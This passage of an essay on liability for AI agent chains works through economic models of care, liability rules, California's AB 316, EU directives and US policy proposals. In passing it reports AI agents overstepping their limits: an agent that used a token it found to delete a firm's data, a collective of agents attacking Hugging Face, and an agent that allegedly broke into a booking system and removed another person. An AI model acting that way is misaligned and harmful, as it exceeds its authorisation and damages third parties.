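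When one company owns all the agents, that company already does the first three jobs. Hugging Face and the state of California could turn to OpenAI, a named company with money and a board of directors. If the law had treated the 1,200 agents as a separate firm, OpenAI could have argued that it was only the owner, and that the victim should collect from that firm, which would have had no assets. The agents are better compared to employees. The law usually attributes what employees do in the course of their work to their employer.

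Punishing the collective would also be unlikely to deter it. A fine works on a firm because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. An agent can lose its run, but some of the agents in July gave up theirs voluntarily once they thought they had little left to gain. To deter, a penalty has to threaten someone who will still be there afterwards and can change how the next model is trained.

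The analogy is more useful in an open network, where there may be no single owner and no common fund. A marketplace for agents could require each collective to register, name a human representative and carry insurance before it takes on work. This would meet List's demand that somebody take over the liability. But a group that forms in the middle of a task, as this one did, would never register, so the scheme would cover only collectives that somebody set up deliberately.

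Partnership law suits such groups better than corporate law. People who run a business together for profit can become partners without registering anything or even intending to, and each partner is then personally liable for the firm's debts. A similar rule for agents would make each company that runs an agent in the group liable for what the group does. It would be harsh on a company whose agent joined for a few minutes and sent one message, and it would give every operator a reason to find out whom its agents are working with.

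## Whether shared liability weakens the incentive to take care

Companies whose agents work together will usually expect to share the bill for an accident. This is the basis of an economic argument that a chain of companies will be less careful than one company working alone:

1. A company takes care in proportion to the loss it expects to bear.
2. A chain splits that loss among several companies.
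3. After the split, each company's part is too small to make care worth its cost.
4. So each company takes less care than it would if it bore the whole loss.

The argument applies even if no one is ignorant or malicious. A company may know exactly how dangerous the chain is and still find that a precaution costs it more than it saves. The argument also applies without a problem of many hands, since a court could hold every company responsible and still leave each to pay a small share of the damages. It concerns the companies rather than their agents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

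### Shavell's model of care

Economists usually analyse liability with a simple model, which Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, explains. A company spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm worth *h*. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

**x + p(x)h**

Suppose one company runs a whole chain of agents. An accident would do $90 million of harm, and the chance of one is 10%. The company can take up to three precautions, each costing $1 million and cutting the chance by 2 percentage points.

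| Precautions | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $9.0m | $9.0m |
| One | $1m | 8% | $7.2m | $8.2m |
| Two | $2m | 6% | $5.4m | $7.4m |
| Three | $3m | 4% | $3.6m | $6.6m |

Society does best if the company takes all three. Under strict liability, the company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It then bears the total cost in the last column, so it takes all three.

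Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if it took less care than the court's standard. Suppose the standard is three precautions. Meeting it costs the company $3 million, and it owes nothing. Taking only two precautions costs $2 million plus an expected $5.4 million in damages, so the company again takes all three.

Both rules lead to the same care here, but strict liability requires a court to measure only the harm. Under negligence, the court also has to determine how much care the company took and how much would have been best.

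Negligence, unlike strict liability, also gives a careful company too little reason to run fewer agents, because the company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. In this example, those accidents do $3.6 million of expected harm. Shavell adds that the same problem affects anything that is hard to write into the standard of care, such as research and development. This matters for model developers because much of what they can do to prevent accidents is research. A court could ask whether a developer ran a standard test, but would struggle to say how much it should have spent on inventing a better one.

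### Three firms and one loss

Now suppose that a model developer, the maker of the agent's software and a cloud company can each take one of the three precautions. The firms are strictly liable and split any damages equally, so each would pay $30 million after an accident.

Suppose three firms share liability for an accident equally, and each can spend $1 million to cut the chance of the accident by 2 percentage points. Each firm's spending would reduce the expected harm to society by $1.8 million but its own expected liability by only $0.6 million. No firm spends the money, whatever it expects the others to do. The expected total cost of accidents and precautions is therefore $9 million, instead of the $6.6 million it would be if all three spent the money.

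The firms also lose from this. If all three spent the money, each would face a total cost of $2.2 million, compared with $3 million if none did. They could therefore gain from a contract that required everyone to take care. But a firm that secretly broke the contract while the others kept it would cut its own cost to $1.8 million, so the firms would need a way to check on one another. That is difficult when they can't see into each other's systems, and impossible when they don't know they are in the same chain.

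The argument is weaker for cheap precautions. When *n* firms split liability equally, each still takes any precaution worth at least *n* times its cost. If each precaution had cost $100,000, all three firms would have taken it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions was probably cheap compared with the harm it could prevent, so shared liability does not easily explain why its API lacked one until after the PocketOS incident.

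*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) reaches a similar result for two firms that dump waste at the same landfill, where each extra load does more damage than the one before. A firm that dumps more pays a larger share of the damages, but it also raises the other firm's bill. Each firm ignores that part of the cost, so both dump too much. Under strict liability, they dump the same amount whether the victim can collect everything from one firm or must collect a share from each, provided that both can pay. The victim recovers the whole loss under either rule, and each firm's final share is the same.

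The economist Bengt Holmström had studied a closely related problem with rewards instead of damages. In his model, the members of a team produce something together, and nobody can observe how hard each of them worked. Each member's pay can depend only on the total output, and the payments must add up to that total, as Border states in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*. A member who works harder then bears all of the effort but receives only part of what it produces. Holmström proved that in general no way of dividing the total gives everyone a reason to work as hard as would be best for the team.

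*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proposes bringing in an outsider to run a scheme in which payments do not have to balance. For the three firms, this would mean charging each the full $90 million. Each precaution would then save the firm that took it $1.8 million, so all three firms would pay for their precautions. Together, though, they would owe $270 million for $90 million of harm. If the victim kept all of it, some people might welcome accidents, so the state would probably have to take the surplus.

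Several legal economists have proposed rules of this kind. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) object in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* that when nobody can observe how careful a firm was, it may also be impossible to prove that the firm had any part in the accident. An agent that passes a task from one agent to another could easily escape notice this way. Rasmusen (1987) argues in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that Holmström's remedy does not generally work when the members dislike risk. A small software company would surely be averse to the risk of a $90 million penalty.

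Holmström's problem depends on outsiders observing only the result. A court that can observe what each firm did can instead excuse the firms that took care.

### When only careless firms pay

Suppose the three firms face a negligence rule with joint and several liability, so the victim can collect the whole loss from any careless firm but nothing from a careful one. If two firms have taken care and the third has not, the chance of an accident is 6%. The careless firm would have to pay the whole loss if an accident happened, so its expected liability is $5.4 million, which it could have avoided by spending $1 million on care.

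Care by all three firms is therefore stable, meaning that no firm could gain by changing only its own decision. If all three neglected care, each would expect to pay $3 million, a third of $9 million, and could avoid that by spending $1 million on care, so neglect by all three is not stable.

William Landes and Richard Posner showed in 1980 that this combination of rules can lead every firm to take the best level of care. Kornhauser and Revesz show that no other outcome is stable. They suppose that both of their firms are careless. Together, the firms must pay for all the extra damage their carelessness causes. If the court has set the right standard, this extra damage is larger than what they save by being careless. However they divide the payment, at least one firm must pay more than it saves and would do better to take care.

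This answers the simple argument's second premise. A chain of firms does not have to split the loss in a way that weakens each firm's incentive to take care, because the whole loss can fall on whichever firm was careless. A firm that would be the only careless one would bear the same loss however many firms were in the chain.

Several liability weakens this effect, because each careless firm pays only its own share and the victim bears the shares of the careful ones. If each firm's share is a third, a lone careless firm expects to pay $1.8 million instead of $5.4 million. That is still enough to make it spend $1 million, but by a much smaller margin.

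The margin disappears if the court charges careless firms only for the extra harm they caused, as in Kornhauser and Revesz's main example. A lone careless firm raises the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, which raises the expected harm by $1.8 million. The firm would expect to pay all of that under joint and several liability. Under several liability it would expect to pay only $0.6 million, so being careless would save it money.

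Landes and Posner's result depends on courts setting the right standard and firms knowing what it is. Carvell and colleagues point out that if both conditions held, courts would rarely see a case with several careless defendants. Yet about 55% of the accidental injury suits they examined from the 75 largest US counties in 1992, excluding car crashes and medical malpractice, named more than one defendant. Naming a defendant does not prove it was careless, but cases with several careless defendants are clearly common.

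Uncertainty about the standard of care can also make firms too careful. Shavell notes that a firm may spend more than is worthwhile to lower the risk that a court will wrongly judge it negligent. Standards of care are much less settled for agents than for bridges, so a developer could take too much care or too little.

### When fault is hard to prove

The negligence rule also depends on a court being able to identify a careless firm. Let *d* be the probability that the court can establish a careless firm's fault, and assume that it never blames a careful firm.

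Under joint and several liability, a lone careless firm now expects to pay *d* × $5.4 million. This exceeds the $1 million cost of care when *d* is above about 19%, so above that point it is stable for all three firms to take care.

The calculation changes if all three firms are careless. Suppose the evidence proves either everyone's fault or nobody's, as a single shared trace might. Each firm then expects to pay *d* × $3 million. If *d* is below about 33%, that is less than $1 million, and neglect by all three is stable.

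Between 19% and 33%, both outcomes are stable, because a careless firm bears the whole loss if its partners are careful but shares it if they are careless too. Two chains with the same technology and laws could therefore differ greatly in safety, depending on how careful each firm expects the others to be.

The result changes again if the proof against each firm depends on separate evidence. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally careless defendants, with a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, each defendant expects to pay $25. Under joint and several liability, the victim collects the full $100 unless both cases fail. If the two cases are independent, both fail a quarter of the time, so the victim expects $75 and each defendant expects to pay $37.50.

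A careless firm therefore risks more when its partners' faults are hard to prove, because it may have to pay for them. Applying the same reasoning to the three firms gives the second row of this table.

| Rule and evidence | Care by all three is stable if *d* is above | Neglect by all three is stable if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability; the evidence proves every fault or none | 19% | 33% |
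| Joint and several liability; the evidence about each firm is independent | 19% | 13% |
| Several liability, with equal shares | 56% | 33% |

The last two rows include a range in which neither outcome is stable, and some firms take care while others don't.

The percentages come from invented costs, but the pattern should hold more generally. Dividing the loss weakens the incentive to take care much more when fault is hard to prove. Tools for tracing failures can therefore affect how careful firms are before an accident, as well as who gets blamed afterwards. A firm can also lower its own *d* by keeping poor records. In this example, a firm that could keep the chance of proof below 19% would have no financial reason to take care, even if both of its partners took care.

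Shavell describes a standard remedy for injurers who often escape liability. If courts hold a firm liable for only one in five of the harms it causes, they can multiply the damages by five so that the expected payment equals the harm. With a 10% chance of proof, damages for the three firms would have to be $900 million for a harm of $90 million. Many companies could not pay that, and damages beyond what a firm can pay add nothing to its incentive to take care.

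### When one firm has no money

Kornhauser and Revesz also examine the case where one of the firms at the landfill has no assets. That firm ignores the damages it could owe and dumps as much as it likes. The other firm dumps less under joint and several liability, where it must pay for all the damage, than under several liability, where it pays only its own share.

That favours joint and several liability only if the second firm can afford the whole bill, so neither rule is always better. Suppose the second firm has $50 million and the damage would come to about $90 million. Under joint and several liability, it would lose everything whether it dumped slightly more or slightly less, so it may stop trying to limit the damage. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads the other to behave as if it were insolvent too. Under several liability, the second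 firm would owe about $45 million, which it could pay, and each extra load would still add to its bill.

Joint and several liability also works better when one firm can influence the others. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour it when one party is well placed to monitor the rest, as a main contractor is with subcontractors. They may prefer to hold each party liable only for its own share of the damage when the parties act independently.

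A chain of agents can contain both relationships. The maker of an agent's software can choose which tools the agent may use, and could refuse to work with a careless provider. A tool's provider often knows very little about the agents that call the tool, so making the provider pay for their mistakes would give it a reason to prevent them but few ways to do so, apart from making its own service safer.

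### What happened when US states cut back joint liability

Most US states have limited joint and several liability, many of them between 1985 and 1992. They typically made a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it bore some minimum share of the blame, commonly 50%. If the old rule had been keeping people careful, accidents should have become more common after these changes.

Carvell and colleagues found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes and drug overdoses fell by 2.8 to 3.4% after US states limited joint and several liability. If every state had done so, that would have meant roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year. They used every US death certificate from 1981 to 2004 to compare changes in accidental death rates between states that had limited the rule and states that had not. They left car crashes out of their main measure because many other laws affect driving,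 and drug overdoses because they seldom lead to lawsuits.

Some of their further checks support the idea that people took more care. The fall was larger where the law had been in place for more than five years (4.6%), and there was no clear effect in the two years before the law changed. Deaths outside hospitals fell at least as much as deaths overall, so better treatment of the injured probably doesn't explain the fall. Car crashes and overdoses, which these laws should hardly have affected, showed no clear change.

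Their explanation is that under joint and several liability, everyone expects the wealthiest defendant to pay, such as the hospital in a case about a surgeon's mistake, so the surgeon has too little reason to be careful. When a state limits the rule, the hospital can reduce its bill by showing that the surgeon was also at fault. People who used to escape notice then have to defend themselves, and even those who can't pay damages may have to spend time and money in court.

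Whether this improves overall safety depends on how the precautions combine. In the earlier example, the approval step and the 48-hour delay were substitutes, because either one alone would have saved the data. In the model that Carvell and colleagues use, splitting the damages makes both firms too careless in such cases, because each firm could have prevented the whole loss but pays for only part of it.

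The delay and the customer alert were complements, meaning neither worked without the other. Splitting the damages makes both firms too careful in this case, since each still pays half of a loss it could not have prevented alone. The simple argument therefore applies best to safeguards that back each other up. This is unfortunate, because engineers often rely on backup safeguards when they don't trust any single one.

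The evidence on deaths is not conclusive. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) found no significant effect from limiting joint and several liability. Carvell and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to treating overdoses separately and allowing for each state's existing trend. Economists have since learned that comparisons of this kind can mislead when states change their laws in different years and the effects grow over time, as they seem to here.

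Accidents may also have fallen for reasons other than defendants taking more care. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability can make safety products cheaper and easier to buy, and that people may take better care of themselves if they expect less compensation.

Other medical studies are consistent with Carvell and colleagues' findings. Currie and MacLeod earlier found fewer complications of labour and delivery after states limited the rule. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka in which preventable medical complications also fell.

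The death certificates offer some support for the first premise of the simple argument. Many states also changed an insurance rule so that defendants no longer had to pay for losses an insurer had already covered. This lowered what defendants could expect to pay, and accidental deaths rose by about 4.5%. But limits on damages for pain and suffering, which also lower what defendants pay, had no clear effect.

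These results don't transfer easily to AI companies. The drop in deaths was concentrated among young children and people over 65, probably in accidents such as falls, with no clear effect among people of working age. A landlord deciding whether to repair a staircase knows much more about who might get hurt, and how, than a company whose model runs inside other companies' agents. Still, the results show that lawmakers can't assume that dividing liability will make people less careful.

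### Customers and reputation

A careless company can expect other losses besides damages. Shavell explains that customers who know how risky a product is will pay less for a risky one, which gives its maker a reason to make it safer even without liability. This could protect a business that chooses between coding agents, but it does little for the customers of a car-rental firm, who did not choose the agent that deleted their bookings.

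Reputational losses have an advantage over damages as an incentive, because the companies do not divide a fixed total. A well-publicised accident could lose each of the three firms as much business as if it alone had been involved. This resembles Holmström's solution, in which the penalties do not have to add up to the loss. If each firm expected an accident to lose it more than $20 million of business, in addition to $30 million in damages, the $1 million precaution would be worth taking even under strict liability with an equal split. But only companies that the public can identify have a reputation to lose, so this incentive would be weakest for the firms hidden deepest in a chain.

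Events in 2026 fit this account. Railway added its delay soon after the PocketOS deletion, and OpenAI paused one kind of training after the attack on Hugging Face, both without a court order. But both companies may also have expected lawsuits. They were also responding to accidents that had already happened, whereas the simple argument is about what companies spend before an accident.

Neither incident shows whether an AI developer takes less care when it expects to bear a smaller share of the loss. A good test would resemble the study of US states and compare many developers' safety spending before and after a change in how much they could owe. On this evidence, the effect of shared liability on AI developers is a prediction based on theory and other kinds of accident.

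### Whose job it is to prevent harm

The evidence about how engineers think is better, and it suggests that people in a chain can take less care even if nobody calculates an expected loss. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that preventing it was somebody else's job, almost always outside their own team.

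Their reasons varied with their place in the chain. One participant who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machinery and whose customer's pipe ends up as a gun barrel. An engineer who had built a translation demo from existing components did not expect anyone to check it for bias, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Further down the chain, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

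Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the others. Modularity makes large systems possible, but it encourages engineers to treat the effects of the whole system as outside their part. Company growth has a similar effect. One participant knew all his company's current clients and was confident that none was doing harm, but said that this would be impossible with 10,000 clients.

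Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole companies in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. In their view, AI supply chains grew out of many separate transactions without a shared plan, and this has led to "assumptions of minimal responsibility" that benefit the most powerful participants. They analyze how these markets work but do not measure what companies do.

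Participants also described motives for taking care. Several thought a reputation for responsible AI would help win customers. One said his company had cancelled a contract after news reports about a customer's unethical use of its software. Another engineer watched videos that a client had supplied for "object tracking" and realised that the system would monitor garment workers on 15-hour shifts, including when they took breaks. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client left. She may have been the only person who had watched the videos, so if the work had been divided slightly differently, nobody would have objected.

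A sample of 27 people, recruited partly through existing contacts, can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also took place before companies began connecting agents on a large scale, and they recorded what engineers said about their work rather than how many accidents they prevented.

The participants' answers do suggest another way that liability could affect care. Nearly half mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company. Such rules had turned a general worry into definite tasks, and engineers could cite them when they raised a concern. Liability might have the same effect even in a firm that expects to pay only a third of the damages. Once the firm's lawyers think it could be sued over an agent's stray deletions, they are likely to ask who is in charge of preventing them, and an engineer who had assumed this was someone else's job may learn that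 she is responsible for it.

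## Ways of assigning liability across a chain

Legislators who want AI companies to pay for harm caused by agents must still decide which company pays. On the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan lists three options for chains of agents from different developers: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. Legislators could also name one party that always pays, or let the companies divide liability through contracts and insurance.

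### The PocketOS deletion under each rule

Nobody has published what the PocketOS deletion cost the car-rental firms, so suppose it cost them $100,000. Suppose also that a court finds Railway 40% at fault, PocketOS 30%, Cursor 20% and Anthropic 10%, and that PocketOS, a small company, can pay only $10,000. These figures are invented, and the example ignores the fact that courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

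| Rule | Railway pays | PocketOS pays | Cursor pays | Anthropic pays | Rental firms' remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $40,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $51,400 | $10,000 | $25,700 | $12,900 | $0 |
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer, if it stands | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability for the model developer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
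| Strict liability for the operator | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Contracts alone, with PocketOS's liability capped at $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $95,000 |

Several liability is the safest rule for a small firm that gets sued, because the firm never owes more than its own share. It is a bad rule for small firms that suffer the loss, such as the rental firms, which would have to win against four companies and would bear the $20,000 that PocketOS owes but can't pay. Kornhauser and Revesz's model of careless firms suggests that it also gives firms the least incentive to take care when fault is hard to prove.

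Under joint and several liability, the rental firms could collect everything from Anthropic, which would then have to recover the other companies' shares. The table assumes that the three solvent companies split PocketOS's unpaid $20,000 in proportion to their fault. If the law left that sum with whichever company the victims had sued, Anthropic would pay $30,000 for 10% of the fault. Anthropic could easily afford this, but a tool provider with three employees and an insurance policy might not survive a similar bill.

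The presumption mainly gives parties a reason to produce evidence. Only Cursor knows whether any of its checks ran, and under the presumption, staying silent would have cost it $100,000. The Supreme Court of California used a similar approach in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had fired carelessly in the same direction, and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from, so the court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his.

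But the presumption fits some chains badly. Cursor is a substantial business, but volunteers can also write an orchestrator, and they are much less able to pay damages than the company that trained the model. An agent that accepts a task through Agent2Agent and passes part of it on is also an orchestrator, so a long chain could contain several companies, each facing the presumption. A court would have to decide whether the presumption applies to the first of them or to the one nearest the harm.

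A rule that names one strictly liable party is the simplest for victims, who need only find that party and show that the agent harmed them. The outcome depends on which party the law names. If it names the operator, the rental firms get $10,000. If it names the model developer, they recover all their losses, but Anthropic pays for a stray token and a missing delay that it had no power to fix. Railway also has less reason to add the delay unless Anthropic can recover money from it. Nuclear law similarly concentrates liability on the plant's operator.

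*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes holding whoever runs the model liable. If Google runs the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google is responsible for what Kimi does, and a private person who runs DeepSeek is responsible for what DeepSeek does. This prevents companies from escaping liability by switching to an open model. In the PocketOS case, the responsible party would probably be Anthropic, unless Cursor was renting the model through a cloud company.

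Another proposal, from a group at Harvard, would classify AI agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever holds the "leash", according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). In the April 2026 incident, several companies had some control over the agent. PocketOS set its task, Cursor could have stopped the command, and Railway could have delayed it.

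Legislators also have to decide whether the chosen party should pay even if it took reasonable care, a dispute that Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes as central. An Australian man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed somebody else. Under a negligence rule, the person who lost the place would have to identify a precaution that some company should have taken, while strict liability would require proof only that the agent removed them.

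### Contracts and insurance

Companies can agree by contract how to divide losses before anything goes wrong, usually with caps, which limit what a supplier owes, and indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's loss. The rental firms were customers of PocketOS, which was a customer of Railway, and so on up the chain. If each contract capped damages at a year's fees, as many software contracts do, a large loss would mostly stay with the customer who suffered it.

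A well-negotiated contract can be better than any general rule, because the companies know which precautions are cheap. For example, Cursor could promise to cover the damage whenever a destructive command gets past its guardrails, in return for PocketOS keeping the approval step switched on. But a firm as small as PocketOS normally accepts a supplier's standard terms, and Cobbe, Veale and Singh found that those terms typically disclaim responsibility. Contracts also give outsiders little protection. The people who arrived on Saturday to collect their cars had no agreement with Railway or Anthropic, and two companies whose agents interact during a task may have no contract with each other.

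Contracts can also supplement the other rules. A law might let the rental firms collect full damages from Cursor, while an indemnity obliges Railway to repay Cursor for part of them. The rental firms would then be paid even if the two companies argued about the indemnity for years.

Insurance helps most when a liable company is too small to pay. If PocketOS had been insured for its share, the rental firms would have lost nothing under several liability. Many ordinary policies neither include nor exclude AI, so it is often unclear whether they cover an agent's mistakes. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* calls this "silent AI" and reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is in such policies. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

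Silent cover may compensate a victim, but it does little to encourage care, because an insurer that never priced the risk of accidental deletions has no reason to charge less to a customer who keeps credentials away from agents. To price that risk, an insurer needs to know which agents, tools and permissions its customer uses, and the customer may not know this if the chain changes with each task.

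### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company sued over Matthias's galloping robot dog, for example, could not escape liability simply by arguing that nobody had instructed the dog to gallop. The company could still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was more at fault.

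Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law does not specify which company is barred from using the excuse. The law's wording seems to bar all three, if each developed, modified or used an AI system involved in the harm. The more serious gap is that each company can still blame the others, and the law has no rule for choosing among them.

AB 316 may also not cover tool providers. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic developed the model, Cursor built an agent on it, and PocketOS used that agent. On a natural reading, Railway did none of these things, because it only ran the service that the agent called. Railway might therefore still be able to argue that an autonomous AI caused the loss, although that argument wouldn't explain why its API had no delay.

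Courts will have to fill these gaps with older doctrines, and Srinivasan identifies three that agents strain.

**Component parts.** A company that supplies a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product, unless the supplier played a substantial role in the product's design. The victim can sue the company that assembled the product. But an agent may choose its own components during a task, and a court would then have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a combination it never specified. In the PocketOS incident, Cursor's maker chose to offer Claude, but the agent itself connected Cursor to Railway's deletion function, using a token it had found. In an interaction failure, where every part works as specified, all the parts' makers could escape liability, and there might be no assembler to sue.

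**Employer liability.** An employer must usually pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applying this rule to AI agents requires someone in the employer's position, but after several handovers between companies, nobody may have authorised the particular agent that did the harm. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's standard restatement of agency law, rejects the comparison altogether. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that she regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality", a tool that is not the legal agent of either its developer or its user.

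If courts agree with DeMott, victims lose automatic liability and must show that a company was careless or that its product was defective. But they also gain, because an employer can escape liability by proving that an employee was acting outside the job, and a company can't use that defense for a tool.

**Joint wrongdoers.** Courts can hold separate companies liable together if they pursued a common plan, or if their separate faults combined to cause one indivisible harm. Companies that have never heard of each other have no common plan. For an indivisible harm, the victim must show that each company contributed, which Srinivasan considers nearly impossible without a record of what the agents passed to each other at each handover.

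She proposes requiring such records by law, along with a verifiable identity for every agent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has already published standard ways to record agents' actions and tool calls. In January 2026 Singapore launched what she describes as the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. Neither the standards nor the framework legally requires anyone to keep the records. Such records would matter less in the PocketOS case than in most, because within days everyone knew which four companies were involved, and a single command caused the damage.

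Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is less worried about old doctrines and calls the belief that AI is uniquely disruptive "technological exceptionalism". In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks AI does pose distinctive problems in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties. A chain of agents from several companies looks like a clear case of a complex system, so his optimism may not extend to it.

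### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act would classify Anthropic as a provider of a general-purpose model, Cursor's maker as a system provider and PocketOS as a deployer. Railway would have no role. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the companies whose tools give agents much of their power are often neither model providers nor system providers, and call this perhaps the hardest part of the problem of many hands for agents. To cover such companies, the Act relies mainly on their contracts with the makers of high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary template terms for those contracts.

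The Act's most demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets into a university, and EU legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A coding agent at a car-rental software company would probably not count as high-risk. If a company adapts somebody else's system for a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider of that system, and the original provider must give it documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. This is a sensible way to combine the two companies' knowledge, but the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk purpose.

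Companies that break the Act can face fines and recalls, but the Act gives the people they harm no right to sue. Gardhouse and colleagues note that victims must rely on other EU law and have limited public information about the systems involved.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with lawsuits over harm caused by AI. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Even if it had passed, it would mainly have helped victims prove their case, and national law would still have determined how defendants split the damages.

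Some members of the European Parliament want to return to the subject. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, said these members worry that people and businesses in Europe are not fully protected when AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

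The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must turn into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If the case is technically very complex, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, provided that the claimant shows it is likely.

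If two or more companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. The maker of a defective component can be one of them if the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. That condition raises the same difficulty as the American doctrine of component parts. A court will have to decide whether a company agrees to every connection when it lets its agent connect to any tool the agent finds.

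The directive would not have helped anyone after the PocketOS deletion. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. PocketOS and the rental firms lost business data, but a family whose agent wiped its photographs could claim. The July attack on Hugging Face would also fall outside the directive, partly because it came mostly from copies of a research model that OpenAI was still testing.

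National courts can also apply their own law when the responsible company is easy to identify. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers, and called the summaries an expression of Google's business activities. That reasoning would make it harder for a company to shift blame to the person who clicked "approve", at least when the company presents the output as its own. It would not determine how two companies share the blame for a joint product.

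### Washington's preference for lawsuits

In late 2026, the Trump administration wants to rely on liability for much of what new safety rules might otherwise achieve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October, a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

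That policy assumes that the courts know who the creator is. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define who must pay when an agent goes wrong, or how careful a developer has to be. Both the developer and the business that uses the model shape its behaviour, so each can plausibly blame the other.

On 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, objected to language that makes agents sound like people, because he thinks companies use it to avoid liability. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, infers from Ferguson's remarks on audit trails that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised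 each task, with what permissions and limits. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

Ferguson's argument works well against the excuse that "the AI did it", but less well for PocketOS, where nobody told the tool to delete anything and four companies had some part in what it could do. Two years earlier, he had also opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought punishing a developer for what others might do with a general tool would discourage innovation. The two positions are compatible if the Rytr case was about misuse by customers and the new cases are about agents that exceed their instructions. A company defending its agent will try to present its case as customer misuse.

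Hacking law has a further gap because the main federal statute applies only when a person accesses a computer "intentionally". The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly suited to agents. Gabriel Weil, another law professor quoted by Stanciuc, thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) therefore proposes changing the law so that AI companies are liable for how their systems behave. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also describes essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

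The main proposals in Congress concentrate on developers:

- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable for not reasonably restricting their models' ability to hack, which is close to a negligence rule.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes its aim as making it easier for third parties to sue.
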